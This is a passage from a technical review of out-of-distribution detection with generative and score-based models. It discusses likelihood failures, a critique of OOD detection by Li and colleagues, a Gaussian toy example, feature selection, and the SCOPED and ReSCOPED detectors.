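The error can have a tiny effect on the training objective. In the earlier example, a low-dimensional region had only 10⁻¹⁵ of the model's probability but an enormous density. If the images in that region never occur in the data, the mistake lowers the model's average log-likelihood by only about 10⁻¹⁵ nats, so training does practically nothing to correct it.

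Le Lan and Dinh doubt the assumption of no overlap, since even slight Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* raises a different objection. Its outlier test succeeded with models whose likelihoods had failed, which suggests that a failed likelihood test doesn't prove the model is badly calibrated. Both explanations can be partly right, because a perfect model can assign a high density to a region with little probability, and an imperfect one can also do so where there should be no probability at all.

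If SVHN's house numbers lie well outside the CIFAR-10 distribution, their exact score norms should be large at low noise levels. But Shoushtari and colleagues found smaller norms for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 when they summed over noise levels, which strongly suggests estimation error in score-based detectors. MSMA can tolerate such errors as long as the norms of OOD images still look unusual.

### Density and the probability of being OOD

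*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes detectors that use supervised classifiers. A classifier trained only to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't have to learn what sets a dog apart from both. The paper's arguments about uncertain class labels, ensembles and training on outliers don't apply to score-based detectors, which use no labels.

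Their argument about generative models does apply to the score. Like Järve and colleagues', it starts from the ratio of the OOD density p(x | OOD) to the in-distribution density p(x). A model of the in-distribution data gives only the denominator. The score is the gradient of the denominator's logarithm, so it has the same limitation.

They illustrate this with in-distribution data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The best density model has μ = 0, but detection improves as μ moves towards minus infinity, with the AUROC rising from 0.855 at μ = 0 towards 0.921. Using the norm of the model's score gives the same AUROCs, because the norm is |x − μ|, which ranks inputs exactly as the density does.

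But the worse density model does better only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the limiting detector would get 0.079, while the correct model would still get 0.855. The example shows how much performance can be lost without knowledge of the OOD data, but it gives no reason to prefer a bad density model when the direction is unknown.

The relation between fit and detection seems to depend on the features and the model family. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50 classifier and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to the in-distribution data got worse, but detection steadily improved. With normalizing flows trained on CelebA, a better likelihood didn't consistently improve the detection of CIFAR-10. In contrast, Ding and colleagues found that diffusion models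 that fit DINOv2 features better also detected more.

Li and colleagues also report that a diffusion transformer failed badly when they used its diffusion loss as the detection statistic. That result is evidence against one-sided denoising error, but it doesn't test score norms with a fitted density.

Their criticism of features matters for ReSCOPED. They trained a linear classifier on features of both in-distribution and OOD images to estimate the best any detector could do with those features. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect when separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unfamiliar classes. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear detector, such as a density or score model, can find differences that a linear classifier misses.

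A second problem is that most feature directions are irrelevant to any particular OOD dataset. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose how many principal components to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best components for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Choosing the noise level for a score-based detector is a similar problem, because the noise level determines how much each direction counts. This may be why SCOPED's best single step varied so much between pairs.

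They add that different definitions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, and that there is no principled way to choose between them. In the two-variance Gaussian, for example, the original typicality test treats outliers A and B alike, but SCOPED's ratio without added noise flags only B.

*SCOPED* acknowledges the criticism and suggests that training the diffusion model on a broader dataset alongside the in-distribution data could reduce the mismatch. A broader dataset could serve as the background in a density ratio, but SCOPED doesn't compute this ratio because it fits its density only to in-distribution values and doesn't use p(x | OOD).
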